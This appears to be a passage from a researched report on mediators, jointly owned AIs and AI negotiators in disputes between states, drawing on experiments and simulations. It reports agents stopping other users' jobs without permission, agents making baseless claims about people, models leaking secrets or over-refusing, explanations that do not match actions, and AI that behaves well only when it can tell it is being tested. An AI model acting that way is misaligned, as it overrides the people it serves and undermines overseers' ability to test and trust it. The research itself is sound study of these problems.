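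Casella and colleagues prove that this holds for even the smallest amount of lying whenever the best program relies on concealment. That is a serious problem for the theory because concealment is the mediator's only advantage over the best direct talks. When a third of the players are strong and the program conceals nothing, a few lies lower the chance of peace only slightly.

The suggested remedy is the kind of adjustment described earlier, which accepts a little more war to give people a clear reason to comply. The table shows how much lying such programs can withstand when half the players are strong. Each program proposes an equal split to two weak players and a 70–30 split to any unequal pair that does not get an equal split. The last column assumes that strong players are honest and expect each other to accept 50.

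| Two strong players get an equal split | Unequal pairs get an equal split | War if everyone complies | Weak players who can lie before strong ones should refuse 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | None |
| 40% | 27.5% | 15% | 20% |
| 30% | 13% | 17.5% | 56% |
| 20% | Never | 20% | 75% |

In the laboratory, the computer treated 38% of weak players as strong and 11% of strong players as weak, including its guesses about players who stayed silent. At those rates, the programs in the last two rows would still have made accepting 50 worthwhile for strong players who expected other strong players to accept. The 17.5% program keeps a small part of the mediator's advantage over the best direct talks, and the 20% program keeps none. Neither program removes the bad equilibrium in which strong players refuse because they expect other strong players to refuse.

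A program that conceals less might also encourage states to arm before any dispute begins. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) studied how institutions that make disputes less likely to end in war can have this effect, since starting a dispute becomes less dangerous. According to Casella and colleagues, they identified mediation with concealment as the only arrangement that avoids it.

### Mistakes that cost the player little

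Even without the fragile concealment, the computer brought less peace than predicted, partly because a player could depart from the best strategy, lose almost nothing, and still make war much more likely. In the sessions with equal numbers of strong and weak players, 93% of people lost less than 5% of what they could have earned against the same rivals when they were strong, and 64% did when they were weak. Random choices would have kept the loss that small for only 11% of the weak players, so people weren't choosing at random.

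At the average rates of honesty and acceptance in these sessions, a weak player who lied gave up about 3 points in a round. If all the weak players had been honest and nothing else had changed, peace would have risen from 55% to about 66%. At the same rates, a strong player who accepted 50 gave up about 4 points compared with fighting, but this mistake helped peace.

When only a third of the players were strong, some strong players claimed to be weak and then rejected whatever the computer proposed. They lost nothing by doing this, because a strong player gets 70 from a weak rival by treaty or by war, but they prevented deals that a weak rival would have accepted. Casella and colleagues suggest that these players may have wanted to trigger the conflict themselves instead of leaving that to the computer. If so, they trusted the computer to be fair but still disliked letting it decide, and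 a government might well feel the same about a program that can end talks by drawing a random number.

### Human mediators without a fixed program

In another 30 rounds per session, the players took turns as mediator. The mediator earned 60 points if both sides accepted the proposal, 20 if either rejected it, and 40 for refusing to mediate. Nobody announced any rules in advance, so the mediator could not commit to a pattern of refusals, and the players could only guess what their messages would lead to.

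The human mediators improvised an approach close to the computer's program, but they walked away less often. When half the players were strong, they walked away from 36% of the pairs in which both players claimed to be strong, compared with 50% under the program. Weak players were more honest with the human mediators than with their rivals, but less honest than with the computer. Peace was about 8 percentage points less frequent with human mediators than in direct talks, a statistically significant difference.

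This fits the theory's claim that a mediator needs to commit to refusals, but it is weak evidence. The mediators were also untrained, anonymous and different in every round, so unlike professional diplomats, they had no reputation to protect.

*Mediated Talk*, a 2023 paper by Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim, reports a related experiment with results more favorable to mediation. As Casella and colleagues describe it, only one side had a secret, and a mediator deliberately scrambled that side's messages. People told the truth more often than without a mediator, and their payoffs improved moderately, though by less than was theoretically possible. Because only one side had a reason to lie, the experiment is further from a dispute between two armed states.

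### Would AI advisers restore the gain?

The results suggest that better calculation could make things worse. The predicted gain might therefore not appear for governments, even though they have more time and expertise than students in a 90-minute session and could ask an AI to do the calculations.

When half the players were strong, people were more peaceful than players following the theory exactly would have been. In theory, strong players should always refuse 50 if there is any lying, but in the laboratory they usually accepted it. If an AI had advised only the strong players and correctly told them to refuse, peace would have fallen from 55% to about 38%, with everything else at the average laboratory rates. If an AI had also advised the weak players, it would have told them to be honest and accept 30, since that was their best strategy against the other participants. Peace would then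 have been 56.25% if the strong players reported honestly, slightly above the 55% the students reached without advice.

To reach 87.5%, each strong side's adviser must be sure that all reports are honest and that a strong rival would also accept half. Even then, accepting and refusing would be equally good for it, so its designers would have to instruct it to accept in a tie. The two governments could agree on this, but either could secretly change the instruction later. Even a small suspicion that the other had done so would bring back the refusals, so they would have to inspect each other's advisers as well as the shared mediator.

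Exact advice looks more useful when a third of the players are strong. In that case, honesty and acceptance were each player's best strategy, given how the others behaved, and full compliance would have raised the rate of peace from 46% to 77.8%. Strong players would again have needed to be told how to break ties, since they lost nothing by lying. In theory, direct talks with a public random draw can do equally well, so two separate negotiators that could make such a draw would not need the mediator.

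These results are calculated from human data. Nobody appears to have published a test of this program with AI advisers, and real advisers might not play exactly as calculated. Real governments may also fear war more than students fear losing points. A strong state that dislikes gambling would accept half despite some lying, which would make the best equilibrium less fragile. Casella and colleagues looked for such caution among their players and found little sign that it explained who accepted. The players could also send only one of two words or stay silent, whereas the AI mediator in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) follows an open conversation and can step in when it turns hostile.

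## One AI owned jointly by two nations: Critch's analysis

The mediators described so far propose one division, and then their job is done. A jointly owned AI might run the gas field for decades, deciding every month where to drill, what to repair and who gets the output. Its owners would have to agree in advance on how it should weigh their conflicting wishes.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch imagined two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on its policy, the rule that determines what it does in every situation, each may prefer to build its own. Critch feared they would then race and leave too little time to make either system safe, so he looked for the terms that would make sharing most attractive to both.

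### Harsanyi's fixed weights

The obvious way to design the shared AI comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Each state has a utility function, U, that scores every outcome by how much the state wants it. The states choose two weights, w, that add up to 1, and the AI takes whatever action has the highest expected value of w_A·U_A + w_B·U_B. If the states agree about how likely everything is, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum for some fixed pair of weights, so the negotiators only have to agree on one of the weights.

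The recipe fails when the states hold different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show this with two people who share a cake and disagree about what colour it will be. To apply their numbers to the gas field, suppose each state values all the gas at 30, half of it at 20 and none at 0. A's forecasters see a 90% chance that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, will form this year, while B's see a 10% chance. El Niño doesn't change the gas's value to either state.

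An equal split is worth 20 to each nation. If the AI instead gives all the gas to A if El Niño forms and all of it to B if El Niño doesn't form, each nation expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to the split.

No fixed pair of weights produces that policy. Whatever the weather, the AI gives all the gas to B if A's weight is below 1/3, splits it if the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to A if the weight is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the AI could choose between them based on the weather, but one of the states would still expect no more than 20.

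### How the weights shift

Before the AI has observed anything, a Pareto-optimal policy does maximise a fixed weighted sum of what the two states expect, provided each state's expectation rests on its own beliefs. A's expectation is an average over everything the AI might observe. Each possible observation, o, counts in proportion to P_A(o), the probability that A gives it, and B's expectation works in the same way. The AI can therefore choose its best response to each observation separately. After seeing o, it should maximise

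w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[U_A | o] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[U_B | o]

where E_A[U_A | o] is the utility that A, with its own beliefs, would expect once it knew o. The starting weights are still there, but each is now multiplied by the probability which that state gave to what the AI observed. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it follows this rule at every step, for some pair of starting weights. If the states always give the same probabilities, the extra factors cancel out and Harsanyi's fixed weights return.

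Suppose A and B start with equal weights and El Niño forms. A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. A now has 90% of the total weight, which is more than two thirds, so it gets all the gas. The next year the states disagree just as sharply about another event, and A is right again. The ratio becomes 81 to 1, which gives A about 99% of the total. If B had been right in the second year, the weights would have returned to 50–50. A state that assigns zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight.

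Critch interprets the shifts in the AI's priorities between the two states as the settling of bets. The AI settles a bet on each thing it observes, and its policy is Pareto-optimal only when there is no further bet that both states would like it to settle. The states agree to the shifts because any other policy would leave out a change that both wanted, so neither has to think that the better forecaster deserves more.

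### Is the gain real?

Whatever the weather, one state gets 30 and the other gets 0, whereas the equal split would have produced 40 in total. Both states expect to gain only because each thinks the other is wrong.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object to calling this sort of trade an improvement. Neither person is making a mistake if they trade because they like different things, but at least one of them may be if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible. They propose a stricter test, which also requires that some single set of beliefs would make the trade attractive to both. The El Niño bet fails this test because A prefers the bet to an equal split only if the chance of El Niño is above 2/3, and B only if it is below 1/3.

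This objection matters more for governments than for private gamblers, because a population that loses its gas income because its weather service was wrong did not choose the bet. A referee raised a related doubt in NIPS's published reviews of a later version of the work (2018), arguing that people often choose a fair deal over a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else, and that they may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

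The theorem also assumes that each state knows what the other believes and still disagrees, which is rarely true of rival governments. If A offers to bet at 90%, B should wonder whether A has satellite evidence that B lacks. Critch acknowledges this and suggests that one side might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. The trade might bring their forecasts closer together, which would remove much of the reason to bet.

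The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. A policy that serves only A is also Pareto-optimal. Critch notes that a real agreement must give each state at least what it would get without one, which the rule alone does not guarantee.

### The loser's reason to leave

B accepts the bet because it expects 27. If El Niño forms, B gets nothing from the AI, but it still has its navy. Suppose each state would end up with gas worth 10 if one walked out and they fought over the field. B would then leave as soon as it lost the bet. If both states foresee that the loser will always leave, the bet is worth only 10 to each, and they would do better with the plain split.

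The two states could make a smaller bet. Suppose the winner's share is worth 25 and the loser's is worth 10. This could happen, for example, if the winner takes all the gas in half of the years and half of it in the others. The loser then has no reason to leave, and each state expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5. In this example, the ability to commit is therefore worth 27 − 23.5 = 3.5 to each state.

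Critch and Russell mention the difficulty in a single clause, noting that the benefits of such contracts depend on both parties still being willing to honour them after the bets are settled. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) examined it more closely in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They built a simple agent that follows the rule and placed it on a simulated frozen lake, a grid with one goal for each of its two principals. The first principal believed that the agent's moves always succeed, while the second believed that the ice sends one move in five astray.

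In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal. Each successful move counted slightly against the second principal, because it had given success a probability of 0.8 while the first principal had given it 1. After eight successes, the second principal's weight relative to the first's had shrunk to 0.8⁸, or about 17% of its starting value, and the agent turned towards the first principal's goal. In a slippery world, the first move went astray. The first principal had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero.

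The researchers then estimated how much reward the losing principal would still expect at each step by running 100 simulations from each position, using that principal's own beliefs. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues remark that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The principals in the experiment could not end it, so the results show when the temptation arises but not what the losing party would do.

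States would have the means to leave the contract. The Pareto-optimal contract deliberately creates the kind of shift in power that Fearon saw as a cause of war. A shared AI that controls the revenue account or weapons could stop B from leaving, but B would then be subject to a powerful machine that gives 99% of its weight to A's wishes. A government that foresees this may never sign. If the AI is weaker, or stands on B's territory, B can shut it down after losing a bet, so A has no reason to rely on it. Critch and Russell leave for later work the case in which the owners keep some active control over the system.

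### Lying to a shared AI

Even if everyone knows a state's exact strength, it can still gain by misstating its beliefs or its values to a shared AI.

A principal can gain by misreporting its beliefs, although one of the NIPS referees expected the shifting weights to discourage this, because a principal gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose A still believes that El Niño has a 90% chance but tells the AI that it's 50%. If El Niño forms, A's reported 50% is still five times B's 10%, so A gets all the gas. If it doesn't form, A's weight falls only to 36%, which is just enough for A to keep half. A now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while B expects 18, less than it would have had from an equal split.

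| What each state expects (A, B) | B reports honestly | B claims 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| A reports honestly | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| A claims 50–50 | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

A does better by claiming 50–50 whichever of these two reports B makes, and B faces the same choice. If both claim 50–50, the weights never change and the gain from betting is lost. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems. He adds that a state could exaggerate how well it would do without a deal to win a higher starting weight.

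Lies about values work in a similar way. Suppose the AI must choose a site for a gas terminal, on A's coast, on B's coast or on a floating platform, by adding up the two states' utilities:

| Site | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's coast | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Floating platform | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| B's coast | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If both states report honestly, the AI chooses the platform. If A falsely claims that the platform is worthless to it, the platform's total falls to 6 and A gets the terminal on its own coast. If B also lies, claiming that both the platform and A's coast are worthless to it, the two coasts tie at 10. A coin toss between them is worth about 5 to each state, less than either would have got from the platform.

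A cleverer formula would not prevent this kind of lying. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible outcomes and people may have any preferences, every rule for choosing is open to it unless one person dictates the result. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorem to an AI that serves several people and learns what they want by watching them. When people care mostly about what the AI will do later, the only predictable rules that are safe from lies are those where one person chooses or the AI picks between two fixed options. Neither would work for a treaty between equals to run a gas field, because the first gives one side all the control and the second allows too few options.

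The theorem requires honesty to be each side's best choice whatever the other does. The mediator in the Hörner model meets a weaker standard, under which honesty is a state's best choice as long as the other state is honest too. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that charge each participant for the effect of its report on the others. Rival states could try this, but they would have to agree on who collects the payments.

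Fickinger and colleagues also tested when a person would benefit from misleading the robot. In a small simulated grid, two people each showed a robot one route, and the robot inferred a shared goal from both. The second person did best by showing the route she preferred when the two people's wishes overlapped, but she did better with a misleading route when the first person wanted something entirely different. This is a problem for rivals, whose wishes conflict more often than those of colleagues.

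A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), showed that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of finding one will not protect the AI. As a remedy, it proposes learning from actions that matter to the people who take them, so that anyone who demonstrates a false preference bears the consequences. In a vote among three people on three options, lying benefits the voter in a third of cases. That share falls to a ninth if casting the vote brings the voter as much direct benefit or harm as the outcome does.

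For states, this means the AI should look at what A spends on its fishing fleet and ignore what A says about fish. But this remedy is weakest when the shared AI is very powerful, which is the case that worried Critch. The more powerful the AI is, the less A's own spending matters compared with what the AI will later do for it. A state might waste a few billion on boats to mislead an AI that is going to control the whole sea.

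*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines the common practice of training an AI on people's choices between pairs of responses. Under one existing method, a single person can ruin the result almost completely by overstating a preference about a feature nobody really cares about. But in the worst case, any method that makes honesty everyone's best choice achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit for k people, or half for two states. The paper also proposes a compromise based on the median of the reports, which removes most of the incentive to lie under certain assumptions. The compromise's guarantee improves as more people take part, so it offers little to a system with two principals. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) likewise offers only partial protection, limiting how much a group can gain by lying.

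Governments advised by AI would probably find out which lies would benefit them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) simulated AI agents that ranked the partners they wanted and a central procedure that paired them. When the agents knew everyone's preferences and the procedure was a type that rewards misreporting, those that misreported their own preferences got better partners.

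### How current AI systems serve several principals

Developers train most chatbots and agents to satisfy one user at a time. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on office tasks in which several people gave instructions to the same AI. The models had to choose between conflicting orders from people of different rank, keep confidential data from people without permission to see it, and arrange meetings.

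Nearly all the models were worse at carrying out instructions when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2% to 91.2%. The models also got worse at protecting secrets as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the data. GLM-5.3 balanced privacy and helpfulness best, scoring 98.1 and 92.9 respectively. It was also the best at arranging meetings, although it failed in a fifth of cases.

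Those scores might be good enough for an office, but a shared AI that holds the positions of both navies' submarines would need to be far more reliable, and intelligence services would press it much harder than the simulated employees did. Its task would also be less clear. Yang and colleagues told the models who outranked whom and fixed the weights in advance, whereas two rival states have no common superior and would argue about the weights.

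If the states don't specify how to combine their preferences, the AI will choose a method for them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models made recommendations to groups without being told how to combine the members' preferences. The recommendations often resembled a known method, such as adding up everyone's ratings or protecting the least satisfied member, but the models' explanations did not always match what they had done. A state that relied on the AI's explanation could be wrong about how the AI was treating it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance, so better engineering would not settle which method is right.

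An AI that works for one side has a related weakness, because models trained to help whoever is speaking can end up helping the other party. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models that represented one person in dealings with others. Instructions about loyalty brought the rate of harmful behaviour down to 19.4% for a Claude Sonnet model. But neither these instructions nor further training removed the trade-off: models that leaked less also refused reasonable requests more often. If A's own negotiator had this fault, it could reveal A's lowest acceptable offer simply because B's system asked politely.

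### Writing the bets into a treaty

The states can bet without a shared AI. Two separate negotiators could agree on a treaty that gives the gas to A if El Niño forms and to B if it does not. Critch and Russell list treaties among the uses of their theorem. *The Design and Interpretation of Contracts* (Eggleston, Posner and Zeckhauser, 2000) describes work in law and economics which suggests that contracts should have many such terms, setting out what each party owes in different possible futures.

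Such a treaty would have to name the events in advance and say who decides whether they have happened. A foreign weather service could do this for El Niño. The states should avoid events that either of them can bring about, since a bet on whether A's fleet stays in port would give A a reason to move it. (A shared AI that adjusts its weights after everything it observes has the same problem.)

Twenty yes-or-no events have more than a million possible combinations of outcomes, too many for diplomats to negotiate a clause for each. The treaty could instead record each state's forecast for each event, the starting weights, and the rule for multiplying those weights. If the events are unrelated, this requires only forty forecasts, twenty from each state. Each state would have to reveal its beliefs about those events but could keep the rest of its files private. It could still gain by misstating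 its forecasts.

A shared AI could also respond to events that nobody had thought to list. Under Critch's rule, it would need to know the probability each state would have given to anything that might happen. No ministry could write all that down, and Critch leaves open how a machine might learn it. Separate negotiators could instead meet every year to add events to the list, as long as they did so before either side knew the outcome.

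The loser would have the same reason to break a treaty as to abandon a shared AI. In the gas example, B gets nothing if it stays after losing and 10 if it leaves. Each state could deposit assets worth more than 10 to it with a third country, and forfeit them if it left. The loser would then stay, and each state could again expect 27 at the outset. The deposit would work just as well under either design, but both states would have to trust the country that holds it.

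## Simulated AI agents with a shared agent, a mediator or neither

In theory, separate negotiators can often match a shared AI if they exchange the right messages, run the right protocol or sign the right treaty. In 2026 several research groups used simulations to test how well AI agents do this in practice. These agents are language models that can operate software on someone's behalf.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

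*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users wanted different things but drew on the same limited resource. The researchers wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and ran most of them 20 times under each arrangement.

- Researchers shared an overnight budget of AI usage that was too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four people had 92 jobs that needed almost three times the budget.
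- Four programmers each wanted a correction added to shared software before a deadline, but the one or two machines that tested corrections could not get through them all.
- Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent had to move a routine appointment and find that patient a new time.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them made a special request, such as paying more than an equal share so that others could pay less.

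The study used two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and one Qwen model (3.8-Max), but it didn't use all of them in every setting. The table gives the results for Opus 5 first, then Sonnet 5. The separate agents could send each other messages.

| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
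| Software deadline | Value of corrections added in time, as a share of the best possible | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, the shared agent honoured the special request about twice as often as the separate agents. The GPT models showed the same pattern. When facts about a patient reached the clinic over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 92.6% of the time as a shared agent and 56.9% as a team.

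The first two measures add up everyone's gains, using weights the researchers chose. A shared agent could therefore score well while giving one user nothing, and a state treated that way would probably leave.

### Why the separate agents did worse

Paliskara and colleagues found different causes in different settings. With the AI budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, and teams spent much of the budget on jobs that never finished. With the software deadline, teams paid little attention to which corrections mattered most. For any two corrections that a team added, the more important one went first only 19–49% of the time, compared with 97–100% for the shared agent.

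Timing was the problem in the group orders. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived. In the clinic, the agents often had the facts but didn't act on them. When facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book.

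These failures of organisation differ from the failure Fearon described, in which each side hides its position to get a better deal. The agents had little reason to hide anything but still missed arrangements that would have served the group better. Two AI negotiators for rival states could have both problems.

Some of the agents' conduct would also be dangerous between states. With the AI budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so scoring the agents on efficiency alone would have rewarded it. In the group orders, more than half of the Claude teams made at least one baseless claim about a person. Claude Opus 5 judged which claims were baseless, including those made by its own teams, and the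 researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. They also could not show that these claims caused the poor results.

### Closing the gap without a shared agent

Fairly simple rules let the separate agents match or beat the shared one. In the clinic, the researchers told each agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from any caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the shared agent's ordinary scores. For the group orders, they reran failed attempts with software that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. With this software, 73% of the failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded when rerun, compared with 46% without it.

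With the AI budget, the researchers added a team leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the leader could change jobs, which made it an arbitrator. In the other it gave advice, and the users told their agents to follow it. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every group size. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs strictly by value, it beat the shared agent in groups of four and eight. That comparison was a little unfair, because the leader was told to put the budget where it did the most good, while the shared agent's users only asked it to do its best for everyone.

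Adding a leader did not by itself help the agents with the software deadline. In the hardest scenario, adding one without guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. Telling the agents which corrections the release manager considered most important helped most. Once they knew those priorities, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one.

Rival states have no release manager. A and B could easily agree that neither AI may sign before it has read every message, which might prevent some blunders, but they would find it harder to agree on whose claims come first, because that is what they are disputing. One instruction to the leader read "A zero allocation is a normal, defensible outcome", which is reasonable for a laboratory's computing budget but not for a state's share of a gas field.

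### A mediator that makes delegation safe

*Worse Together* gave the agents a coordination problem. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined commitment, using games in which each player gains by not cooperating. It tested four ways to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish AI agents, including a mediator to which players can hand over their decision.

The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to keep their patrol ships out of the disputed water (cooperate) or send them in (defect). With the experiment's payoffs, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state gets 1 point more by defecting. So both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 2.

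The next case adds a mediator that decides for any state that delegates to it. Its rule is public. If both states delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that one. The table shows A's points.

| A's choice | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never gives A less than defecting, and it gives A more if B delegates too. A doesn't have to trust B, because if B stays outside and defects, the mediator defects for A. If the mediator also cooperated for a state that delegated alone, B could stay outside, defect and collect 3.

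This mediator has more power than one that can only recommend. A recommendation would not solve the game, since a state would still do better by defecting, whatever the mediator advised. But the mediator imposes nothing on a state that does not delegate to it, so it is weaker than a full arbitrator. It also needs only a record of who has delegated, not confidential files, so A can use it without revealing anything about its navy.

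The rule does not guarantee cooperation. If B defects, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

### Which methods worked for which models

Tewolde and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games with a similar conflict between private and common gain. They told each model to maximise its own points. Each model proposed a rule for the mediator, all the models voted on the proposals, and the winning mediator was then available to everyone.

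Contracts worked similarly, but they changed the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract could make any player who defects give 2 points to the other player. A lone defector would then get 1 point instead of 3, so cooperating would always score higher. A contract took effect only if every player signed, and the software transferred the points automatically.

The other two methods relied on memory. In repeated play, the same players stayed together and could see what each had done in the last three rounds. In the reputation games, partners changed each round, but players could look up a new partner's record.

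The table shows average results over the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 100 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Model | No method | Repeated play | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 7 | 59 | 70 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 9 | 63 | 87 | 106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 13 | 65 | 85 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 62 | 86 | 56 |
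| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 59 | 76 | 83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9 | 54 | 58 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | 50 | 24 | 45 |

(A model can score above 100 if the others pay it more than it pays them.)

Without help, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Reputation helped little. The score was 32 when players saw only their partner's record and 23 when they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners, although in theory the extra information should have helped.

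The mediator did well with the four stronger entries and badly with GPT-4o, which did not delegate consistently. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

The players were fairly good at designing mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and one of the other games, 80–89% of proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was roughly 22% lower in the remaining two games, where GPT-4o and either Qwen3-30B or GPT-5.2 made faulty proposals. One good proposal was often enough, because the other players could recognise it and vote for it.

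The researchers also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Without repeated play, a mediator or contracts, cooperation fell to about 2 on the scale. With any one of these, it rose to 99 or 100. Governments would also drop an AI that kept losing, so under the right rules, competition between AI suppliers could push towards cooperation.

### A market with saboteurs

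Contracts did better than mediators in CoopEval, but mediators did better than contracts in a more realistic setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 traders, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each could produce one of three goods but benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. In any exchange, a trader could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. The researchers added 16 saboteurs that always cheated over 200 rounds.

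Mediation worked best of the eight arrangements. If both traders delegated an exchange, the mediator carried it out and neither could cheat. Honest traders earned 1,556 points on average, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk. They earned more in the last 50 rounds, when saboteurs made up almost half the market, than in the first 50.

Contracts brought 1,130 points, less than talk alone. A trader had to propose the contract, wait for a signature and then deliver, and many offers lapsed or were refused. Traders broke 21% of the contracts that came due, even though the penalty was twice the value of a traded unit. In CoopEval, signing took one step and the contract could make cooperation the better choice outright. The conflicting results suggest that the success of contracts depends heavily on how easy they are to sign and how well the penalty matches the gain from breaking them. The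 mediator prevented cheating, so no penalty was needed.

Ng and Shen then used AI saboteurs to attack the mediated market. The most effective attack mixed real trades with rumours that nobody could check, such as a claim that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It cut honest traders' earnings by 13.3%, mainly because they traded less with one another. Such rumours would be an obvious tool for a third state that wanted A and B to fall out.

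These figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only once. Their first and crudest AI saboteurs appeared to raise honest traders' earnings by 14%. The researchers attribute this to the extra trading partners, but it could also be chance, in which case the 13.3% loss could be chance too. Nobody attacked the mediator, which the simulation software controlled and guaranteed to be neutral.

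### Committing by showing the code

Two separate negotiators can also solve the prisoner's dilemma without a mediator if each can read the other's program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that receives the other's program as input and then chooses a move.

Suppose A submits this program: "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect." B can believe this promise because the program itself carries it out. If B submits an exact copy, both cooperate and B gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B does best to copy. The same reasoning applies to A.

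The copying rule is very brittle, because two programs that do the same thing but differ by a single comma would defect against each other. Rival states are unlikely to write identical software, so later researchers looked for programs that respond to what the other program will do, however that program is written. One such program searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other side will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

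Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other if they can search long enough for a proof, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed this in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) using Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, if a system can prove the statement "if this claim has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the claim. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. If that claim had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate. The quoted statement therefore holds, and by the theorem the claim has a proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues rebuilt this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

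Duclaux and colleagues also show that the method fails if each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other can see. B could then replace a cooperative program with one that looks the same but defects. A can't respond to a difference it can't observe, so B gains by cheating, and A can gain in the same way. They prove that the only stable outcomes are then the ones the game had without any programs, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

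This result is a problem for a state that can only test its rival's AI from outside. Testing deters cheating only if the AI cannot tell a test from a real negotiation. If it can, and state A's inspectors send state B's negotiator a thousand practice cases, B can build a system that behaves well on those cases and differently on anything else.

### Can language models use each other's code?

An AI negotiator is a language model with billions of parameters, and nobody can prove what it will do. But it can write a short program and let that program make the binding decision. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models do this.

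They first checked whether models understand such programs by taking 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. That is impressive for models of that period but not accurate enough for a treaty, where one misread program could be a disaster. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also relies on language models to interpret each other's programs approximately, which avoids the search for proofs but gives up the certainty they provide.

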